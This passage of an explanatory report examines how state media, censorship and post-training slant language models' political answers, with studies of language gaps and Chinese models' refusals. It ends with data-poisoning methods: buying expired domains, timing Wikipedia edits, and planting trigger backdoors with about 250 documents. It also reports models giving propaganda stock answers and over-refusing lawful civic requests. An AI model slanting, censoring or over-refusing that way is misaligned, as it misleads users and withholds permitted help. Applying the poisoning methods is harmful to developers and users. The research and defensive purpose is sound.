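The 6,400 examples held at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny fraction of Llama 2's original training data. But they came last in training, and the researchers warn in their Good Authority article that recently added documents have more influence. In ordinary pretraining, state news is scattered through the whole corpus. The effect also shrank when the team translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, so a developer that does a lot of post-training in Chinese might weaken it further. The 80% measures how often an answer became more favourable, which could happen through a slight change of tone.

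### Asking in Chinese and in English

If state news influences commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and tested it on GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They asked the model the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language, without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants chose the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

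The team then used AI judges to compare answers from more models on 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the more capable models leaned further towards favourable answers in Chinese. The Chinese-language answer was the more favourable one in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

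The team repeated the test with real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, because questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask. They took 822 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers' sampling suggests that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, users asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, and a slant in that text could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

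The last study looked beyond China. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy would affect most of the text in that language. Vietnam and Iceland qualify, but no Spanish-speaking country does. The researchers asked four models a total of 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the country than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

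### Other explanations

A gap between two languages can have many causes. The team checked several of them.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in Chinese are kinder to every country | Ask about Britain and the United States | No clear gap |
| Any Chinese text makes a model kinder to China | Train on three kinds of Chinese text | All three did, but scripted news did most |
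| Translation changed the tone | Show each pair of answers in both languages | Results average the two, and questions not about China showed no gap |
| The AI judge is biased | Use human judges, correct for the AI's errors, and swap one AI judge for another | Similar results |
| English is the unusual language | Compare the 37 languages with Spanish and Chinese instead | Same pattern, except for Claude Sonnet when compared with Chinese |
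| Languages of unfree countries get kinder answers about everything | Ask about the United States and China in the 37 languages | No similar link to press freedom, though languages of less free countries were somewhat kinder to China |

These checks address translation and the AI judge well, but they are weaker against the possibility that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English. The training experiment shows that scripted news has an effect beyond this general tone, but not how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude comes from each. The two are hard to separate even in principle, because decades of controlled news have influenced what people in China believe and write.

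The studies do not rule out post-training as another cause. Companies may put more work into English answers about politics than into Chinese ones, and the people who rate the answers may also differ. These differences could create a gap between the two languages even if the pretraining data had no slant in either. The comparison across 37 countries makes this less likely as a full explanation, since a company's post-training would have to vary with press freedom. But countries with less press freedom also tend to be poorer and have less text online, which could affect a model's answers in other ways.

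A gap also does not show which answer is more accurate, because all six studies measured only the presence of text or the tone of answers. English-language writing about China has its own slant, and an answer can be more favourable because it corrects an unfair slant. Most political scientists would say that the favourable answer to a question like "Is China an autocracy?" is wrong, but many of the questions asked for an opinion of a leader or an institution, and those questions have no agreed answer.

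The best test would be to train two large models from scratch on the same data, except with state-coordinated media removed for one. Waight and colleagues considered this too expensive. They argue that state influence best explains the results of their six studies together, though they consider none decisive alone. This conclusion is reasonable because the training experiment showed, under artificial conditions, that state media can change a model's answers, and the predicted pattern also appeared in tests of commercial models. Together, these results make it likely that state media has changed some commercial models' answers, but by an unknown amount.

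### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, writes in a blog post that the team reran some of the tests on models from 2026. He reports that every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and that newer models tended to be even more positive in Chinese than older ones. Across 38 countries, one more than in the paper, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

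Messing also ranked nine newer models by how favourable they were to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, developed under China's rules, was the most favourable in both languages. In English it used official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss the most slanted models, because a model that leans the same way in both would show little difference.

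The newer models also completed many more of the memorised phrases, but part of that increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, explains that the team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The team also began counting the expected ending wherever it appeared in a model's reply, which can only raise the number of matches, but they applied this change to the old models too. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones is safer because each model completed both under the same conditions. The newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

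These reruns covered models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which their makers have since replaced. The results make it hard to dismiss the findings as a fault of early chatbots. They add no evidence about the cause, however, because the reruns repeated the memory tests and language comparisons but not the training experiment.

### What censorship removes

A government also influences a corpus by keeping text out of it. This is harder to measure because a matching program can only find text that exists. Researchers have instead compared Chinese corpora that censors control to different degrees.

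*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), which predates ChatGPT, compared word embeddings trained on two Chinese-language encyclopedias. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it. One set was trained on Baidu Baike, which is run by a Chinese company that has to follow censorship rules, and the other on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in mainland China. In the Baidu embeddings, words such as "democracy" and "freedom" were closer to negative adjectives than in the Wikipedia embeddings, while words connected with the Communist Party and social control were closer to positive ones.

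They then used both sets of embeddings in programs that classified news headlines as positive or negative. The programs were otherwise the same and were trained on the same labelled examples, but they classified political headlines differently. A developer with no political aim could therefore have introduced the slant by choosing a convenient encyclopedia. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of censorship, since the two encyclopedias also have different authors, and people who expect censors to delete a sentence may never write it.

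*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compared large language models' answers in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, with their answers in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The answers in simplified characters showed more signs of censorship. This is a closer comparison than Chinese with English, because the two scripts write largely the same language, but much of the text in traditional characters comes from places where Beijing's censors have had less power. Some of the difference is probably ordinary political opinion, since people in Taiwan also disagree with Beijing for reasons unrelated to censorship. However, the Llama experiment found that training in simplified Chinese strongly affects answers in traditional Chinese, which would make the gap between the scripts smaller than the full effect.

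Censorship may also help explain why the general web pages in that experiment made Llama 2 more favourable to China, even though the team had removed everything that resembled state-coordinated media. Much of the remaining text came from the mainland Chinese web, where critics of the government cannot publish freely. Text from that web would lean towards the government even if officials had written none of it. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because there is no uncensored version of the mainland Chinese web for comparison.

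A developer that finds too many state articles in its corpus can delete some, but it cannot restore articles that censors took down before a crawler arrived or that nobody dared to write. It would have to look for other text on the same subjects, perhaps from Taiwan or from Chinese writers abroad.

### State media in other languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, from October 2026, measures how much other governments' media contribute to training data. The researchers searched FineWeb, a large public training corpus, for the web addresses of state media outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control them. They defined state media broadly, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

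Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the change came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and in 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level. The researchers attribute the 2024 drop to publishers blocking crawlers. They applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, had just been moved from independent to controlled in those ratings. The share still rises under the 2022 ratings, from 33% to 82%.

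State media of all kinds made up only 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so the percentages sound more alarming than they are. Multiplying these figures by the controlled outlets' share gives about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, which means controlled outlets take up little more of the corpus than before. The larger change is that independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared from it, along with some of the reporting that could have balanced the rest. These shares may understate the influence of state media on political answers, since most web pages are not about politics.

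Counting by web address also misses copies of state media articles on other sites. State media sites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, while the text matching described above found state-coordinated language in 1.64% of CulturaX. The corpora and definitions differ, but the comparison suggests counts for other languages may also be too low.

State media makes up a much larger share of the pages in some languages with little text online. It supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The whole Uyghur collection had only 166,000 pages, compared with 636 million in Chinese, so one active news site can change the share a lot. About 60% of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian came from outlets rated as controlled, and most of the others had no rating. The Uyghur state media pages may not all come from Chinese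 outlets, because the database now also rates as controlled the American agency that owns Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur for years.

State media can supply a high share of a language's pages without being propaganda. It supplied 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.8% in Māori, all of it from independent broadcasters. Without these pages, models would have less high-quality text from which to learn these languages.

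Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, repeats its main ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Belarusian state media seems to fit this description better than Chinese state media, though nobody has yet run the Llama experiment in Belarusian. Their side study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries suggests that health agencies can influence answers in the same way as state media.

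State-controlled outlets publish a great deal and rarely charge for it, because they aim to reach people and the state covers their costs. Independent newspapers need paying readers, and some have sued AI companies for using their articles without payment. As a result, state-controlled outlets make up a larger share of the training data than they otherwise would.

### When a chatbot looks up state media

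The same imbalance affects retrieval. FDD (2026), a memo from the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often send users to state media because it is free, while prominent Western outlets have paywalls. Most major news sites also block the AI companies' crawlers.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested how state media affect answers about territorial disputes. It asked 720 questions about 251 territories, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine, in the languages of the countries that claim each one. The sources differ sharply on such questions. An English-language Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had "annexed" it. Russian state-controlled outlets had also published about 216,000 articles in English, compared with about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones, so a search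 in English is far more likely to find the Russian version.

Four models answered the questions with no documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media. In some tests, the researchers gave a model only articles from the country whose language was used in the question. In others, they gave it articles from all the countries that claimed the territory. They treated Wikipedia's answer as correct. They then compared how often a model's answers matched it in the language of the country that controls the territory and in the other claimants' languages.

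State media from one country shifted the answers towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English, which governments use to address foreigners. In that case, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the others. The researchers could not tell whether English had a stronger effect because the English articles were more one-sided or because the models gave more weight to English text.

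Giving the models articles from every side made their answers more consistent across languages, but these tests had the lowest accuracy when measured against Wikipedia. With state media articles, accuracy in English fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model and source, stayed about the same in six and rose in two. Wikipedia articles improved it in seven of eight cases, though Wikipedia had an advantage because it was also the standard for accuracy. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at weighing conflicting sources.

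A slant from retrieval is easier to correct than one from training, because the provider can change which sites the search tool uses without retraining the model. Users can often see the source too, since many chatbots link to the pages they used. If a model learned to say "rejoined" in pretraining, it gives no link for the word, and its developer probably could not identify the documents it came from.

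## What censorship do models built under Chinese rules show, and how much comes from the data?

Any developer that trains on Chinese web pages picks up some state news, but companies in China also have to follow government rules on training data and model answers. Their models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than Western models do and repeat the government's position more often. It is harder to say how much of this comes from training data, because a company can get similar results through post-training or a filter on its website.

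Some censorship is easy to see because the model refuses to answer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 model to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it replied that it could not answer. Other censorship works by omission. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu describe a Chinese model that called internet censorship lawful management and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. They also found false statements, such as one model's claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

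Official framing means describing a subject in the government's terms. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model called the flag of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, "a flag of Taiwan Province".

### How often do Chinese models refuse?

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The others were three GPT models from OpenAI and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, cases reported by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The researchers generally asked each question 100 times because a model's answers vary.

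When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No Western model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions about subjects that people in China can discuss or look up. If the Chinese models had refused because they were technically weaker, they should have done badly on those questions too.

False and empty answers separated Chinese from non-Chinese models less clearly. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested by the authorities. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. A model may also get a little-known dissident wrong because it lacks information, not because it is censored.

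ChatGLM refused least, possibly because the version tested dated from before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may also be a reason. Three of their four Chinese models are now old, and they wrote the questions in June 2023, according to the article's supplement, so the study doesn't cover later events.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on what researchers ask and what they count. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed. Through DeepSeek's own online service, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), R1's reasoning, the notes it writes before answering, contained some of the topic's words, but its answer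 contained none. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

Naseh and colleagues got a very different result from the same model. They wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. It censored the fewest questions about the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to China's great famine, but that was still two-thirds of them. The researchers counted stock answers as censorship if they praised China or repeated its official position. Qiu and colleagues' two categories would miss such an answer if it stayed on topic.

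R1 censored far more often with stock answers than with outright refusals. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 refused outright in 2.7% of these cases and gave a stock answer in the rest. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it declared that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. An audit that searched only for apologies and refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship.

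### From refusal to official framing

Yang and colleagues measured official framing separately from refusal. They tested nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese, and collected 21,708 responses in Chinese and English. Most of the 200 main images showed subjects that China censors, such as the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Two AI models judged every response, and three human experts checked a sample of 200.

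The Chinese models used official framing in 12.9% of responses and the two Western models in 4.0%. The rates were 18.4% and 5.9% on sensitive images, and 3.5% and 0.4% on less sensitive ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao. But the size of the gap is uncertain. By one AI judge's ratings, official framing was about three times as common in the Chinese models as in the Western ones. By the ratings of the other AI judge and the human majority, it was 1.6 times as common. With only two Western models, the difference was not statistically significant. The AI judges also missed more than half of the cases that most human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

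Omission was too common to be good evidence of censorship here. About 85% of all responses left out expected facts or got some wrong, and the Western models did this slightly more often than the Chinese ones. All nine models were small and often failed to recognise the person or event in a picture, which they must do before they can give the official version. When prompts named the subject in words instead, the rate of official framing rose from 9.8% to 36.5%, and models refused a quarter of the time.

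The study also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Official framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the newest differs from the others in design as well as training. The typical answer also became about four times as long, which gives a model more room to include an official phrase. Because the newer models refuse less, a user might well conclude that they are more open.

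### Which requests do they refuse?

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated a lot of criticism of the government but removed posts that could help people organise. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots follow the same pattern. Its four main Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote requests about lawful, peaceful political activity in the voice of an ordinary citizen, and changed only the names of the cities and the government between versions.

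The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in other countries and 29% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in Canada, but declined when the request was set in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The models refused 60% of requests for help with organising other people and 33% of requests for help with research and writing done alone. Even when people wanted to support the government, the models refused 54% of their requests to organise and 24% of the others. This follows the censors' old pattern, but the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could tell the difference, since they correctly labelled 95% of such requests as not mobilising anyone when the researchers asked them to classify the requests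 instead of helping. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because they risk punishment for allowing forbidden content. Censoring too much also deprives the government of useful information about public complaints, but companies don't bear that loss.

The same study found less support for a broader claim. On requests for harmful help, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other kinds. This difference could easily have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out the two most permissive American models.

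### Models built abroad on Chinese ones

Because many Chinese models are open-weight, companies elsewhere can build their own products on them. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies for the China Media Project, including several built abroad in this way, and found none completely free of information guidance. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the research. The researchers read the answers for signs of guidance, such as political slogans, missing criticism and praise for the government's efforts, and asked a question three times if they doubted the first answer. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often the models gave guided answers.

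Abeja, a Japanese company, built its model on Qwen2.5. When researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on DeepSeek's V3. When the researchers asked it in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

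Some of the slant in these products favors governments other than China's. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked in English, it described abuses in Emirati prisons in Yemen, but its Arabic answer called the same information unreliable. Chinese training data is unlikely to explain the Arabic answer, so the slant probably came from the university's developers or the Arabic text they used.

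### Western models refuse too

Auditors can easily mistake ordinary caution for political censorship if they have no comparison group. Naseh and colleagues examined an older public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and found that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so refusing them had little to do with China.

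Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, 2025) tried to separate safety refusals from political ones by removing the harmful request. They took the topics from 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and asked seven models, most of them Western, only whether they could answer questions about those topics. They counted any refusal as censorship, and most of the models showed some. But a model may refuse a vague question for reasons unrelated to politics, so this method probably overcounts censorship.

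Western models also treat China differently from other countries. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. Their developers may want to protect users from arrest, or the models may have learned from their training data that organising a petition in China is dangerous. If the same reasons apply equally to Chinese models, they explain about 23 points of the 62-percentage-point gap between those models' refusal rates for China and for other countries. The other 39 points would need another explanation, most likely one connected with Chinese rules.

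Models built outside China are slanted too, as the differences between Chinese and English answers in ChatGPT and Claude showed. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it evaluated, using a text classifier that told censored from uncensored writing with 91% accuracy. Western companies do not have to follow Beijing's rules on political content, so the slant their models share with Chinese ones more likely comes from training data.

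### How can researchers tell the causes apart?

Chinese companies work on both data and filters. In a report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the internet regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content. Researchers can make four comparisons to find out where a particular model's behaviour comes from.

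| Comparison | Sign of pretraining data | Sign of post-training | Sign of a run-time filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and chat version | Both give the official line | Only the chat version does | Neither does without the company's service |
| Local and hosted use | The behaviour remains when users run the model themselves | The behaviour remains when users run the model themselves | Only the hosted service blocks the answer |
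| Reasoning and final answer | The reasoning contains the same gaps or slant | The model skips its reasoning or ignores it | A normal answer appears and then vanishes |
| Two languages | The slant follows the available text, even in foreign models | The slant follows the languages that the developer worked on | The filter misses some languages |

These signs are not conclusive. A company might use more than one method, and post-training can create a slant or hide one that came from the data.

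### Base models and chat versions

None of these audits directly compared a base model with its chat version. A close substitute is to compare DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which came from the same base model but differ in their later training. Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and V3 censored 13% of them. Choosing prompts this way exaggerates the difference, but R1 also censored more than 90% of the fresh questions on most subjects. The models' shared pretraining data can't explain such a large gap.

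DeepSeek also built R1-Zero from that base model. It trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics, without first showing it sample answers. Colville and colleagues found almost no information guidance in R1-Zero, but some of the highest levels in R1-0528, a later version of R1. They give no rates, but the contrast also suggests that most of the official answers came from post-training.

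DeepSeek also made six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, many of which R1 had written. None of the six censored more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts, and the rates were similar for the models based on Qwen and those based on Llama. Alibaba's pretraining data had evidently not made Qwen unable to discuss these subjects. But the test counted only refusals and stock answers, so it could have missed a milder slant.

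A developer needs very little data to add this kind of censorship in post-training. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more questions on other sensitive subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions. The experiment shows that a company could censor a model without changing its pretraining corpus, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek used this method.

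### Local and hosted use

R1 gives its stock answers even when people download the model and run it themselves, so the answers can't come only from a filter on DeepSeek's website. But DeepSeek's hosted service does add a filter. In Qiu and colleagues' test, four of the 12 blocked topics returned the message "Content Exists Risk", which comes from the service, not the model. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot end some conversations and erase them from the user's history. Ryan and colleagues, whose study the Human Rights Foundation funded, found several layers of censorship when they tested Chinese models with 200 sensitive images.

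Hosting can also make a model more open. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi-K2-Thinking the same questions on its maker's international website, where it could search the web, and on Hugging Face, where it could not. On Hugging Face, it repeated the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. On the website, it gave balanced answers to some of these questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. It began answering others from foreign sources, but a filter cut off the answers and replaced them with refusals.

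Many audits mix these layers. Pan and Xu reached models through the companies' APIs, and Liu and colleagues counted a block by the hosting company as a refusal. Their rates reflect what a user of the service might get, so we can't use them to work out how much of the censorship the model learned.

### Reasoning and final answers

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the censored cases that Naseh and colleagues collected, it left the reasoning blank and gave a stock answer or refusal. A general slant in web pages is unlikely to teach a model to do that, but post-training on examples with no reasoning could, as the experiment with 30 added answers suggests.

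Qiu and colleagues found a different pattern, in which R1 reasoned about the topic and then gave an unrelated answer. This suggests that something other than a lack of data changed the answer, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem because the prompt included the topic, and R1 could repeat the prompt's words without knowing anything about it. The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and found that R1's answers mentioned transparency, accountability and civic action less often than V3's. But V3 censors some subjects itself, so its answers are not a neutral standard.

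Colville and colleagues tried to reveal hidden instructions in a Qwen3 model by writing the start of its reasoning. They wrote that the model needed to remember its "fine-tuning knowledge" about China, and the model continued with a list of rules, such as to stay positive and avoid criticism. This is weak evidence of how Alibaba trained the model, because the opening strongly suggested that a list of rules should follow, and the model might have made them up.

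### One language and another

Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was small compared with the gap between Chinese and Western models. If Chinese web text were the main cause of the censorship, the models should have censored much less in English. The result doesn't rule out training data as the main cause, though, because a model can carry what it learned in Chinese over into English, and Chinese companies have to filter their English data as well.

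Some differences between languages are the opposite of what the training data would predict. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3 aggressively defended China's policy in Xinjiang in English, but cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. English has far more critical reporting on Xinjiang than Thai does, so the training data alone should have made the model more critical in English than in Thai. Alibaba may have put more post-training into English answers. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about other countries was also much larger in English than in Chinese. In Chinese, the models more often deflected, for example by directing people to official channels, but the gap was still smaller in Chinese when the researchers counted deflections as refusals.

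The pattern of official framing is closer to what training data would produce. In Yang and colleagues' study, every model used it more often in Chinese than in English. The rate rose from 7.1% in English to 18.7% in Chinese for the Chinese models and from 1.6% to 6.4% for the Western ones, and the increase in the odds was about the same for both groups. Western developers have no obvious reason to teach their models Beijing's phrases, but Chinese web pages contain plenty of them. Still, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing languages can't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training.

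### What the model must have seen

Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages when Colville and colleagues ran it outside Alibaba's service. A model that can discuss a banned subject without looking it up must have learned about it in training, so the keyword filters that Chinese companies have to apply to their data evidently had not removed the subject. The rules let some forbidden text through, and a filter built on Chinese keywords may also miss English pages.

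But a model's ability to answer questions about an event doesn't show that its training data is balanced. Qwen2.5 could still answer a basic question about the protests even if it had been trained on a thousand official accounts of them and ten by witnesses.

The evidence suggests that refusals and stock answers come mainly from post-training, with filters adding more in hosted services. Training data probably contributes more to official framing than to refusals and stock answers, but nobody has measured how much.

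Comparing base models directly with their chat versions would help, and it would not be difficult, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have published base versions of some of their models for anyone to download. Researchers could give a base model the opening of a sentence about Tiananmen Square, measure the probability of each possible ending, and repeat the test on the chat version. If the base model favoured "massacre" and the chat version favoured "incident", the change would have come from post-training. If both favoured "incident", the data would be the likelier source, although some developers add sample questions and answers late in pretraining, which would make the result harder to interpret.

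## How does data poisoning work, and how many documents does it take?

State media influences models through the volume of its text, while an attacker who wants one specific behaviour may need far less. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger. But a more harmful behaviour took hundreds of thousands of documents to plant reliably, so the number depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants.

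### What counts as a successful attack?

Suppose a developer has a large set of clean documents and an attacker adds a much smaller set of poisoned ones. Call the model trained on the clean documents *M*₀ and the model trained on both sets *M*₁. The attacker has chosen a trigger *t* and a behaviour *b*. A backdoor works if, for an ordinary question *x*:

*M*₁(*x*) ≈ *M*₀(*x*)

*M*₁(*x* + *t*) → *b*

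The first line means that the poisoned model answers ordinary questions as a clean one would. The second means that it does what the attacker wants when the trigger appears. For the ministry's archive, *t* was the name of a treaty and *b* was an answer citing a clause that doesn't exist. A developer in this position has no clean copy to compare with *M*₁, and ordinary tests check only the first line.

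Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the intended behaviour. They also test prompts without the trigger, and sometimes prompts with a phrase similar to it, to check that the model otherwise behaves normally.

Other attacks have no trigger and change the model's answers for everyone who asks about a subject. The attacker doesn't need to get a special phrase into anyone's prompt, but anyone who tests the model on that subject can see the result. An attacker may also want to make the model worse at everything.

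### How could an outsider get documents into a dataset?

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether that was realistic. They studied ten image datasets whose compilers publish only a list of web addresses, with a caption or a name for each picture. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the compilers saw them. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in each dataset.

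Even less than that can matter. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of a dataset of about 400 million and trained an image model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and, without serving any pictures from them, counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

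Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because AI developers train on copies that it makes twice a month, not on the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes. But Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could change one shortly before it is copied, and the copy would keep the false version even after volunteers corrected the article.

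Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain method on two of the datasets and found none. After a warning from the researchers, the compilers of six of the ten datasets added checks that a downloaded picture matches the original. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or waiting for moderators to review recent edits.

### Does poison survive post-training?

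The effects of poisoned pretraining data can persist through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this from start to finish. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, then post-trained them as chatbots. Their four attacks aimed to make a model produce gibberish, favour a particular claim, comply with harmful requests or reveal its hidden instructions. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack still had an effect when only 0.001% was poisoned.

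In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 0.1% of the data would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 44,000 books. If an attack always needed the same share of the data, large models would be much harder to poison than small ones, because developers train large models on more text.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

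They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a chatbot useless whenever it reads a web page that contains the trigger. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which comes from the same penalty that pretraining uses:

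perplexity = exp(average penalty per token)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in 50, the text has a perplexity of 50. Random words have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and they considered the attack a clear success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

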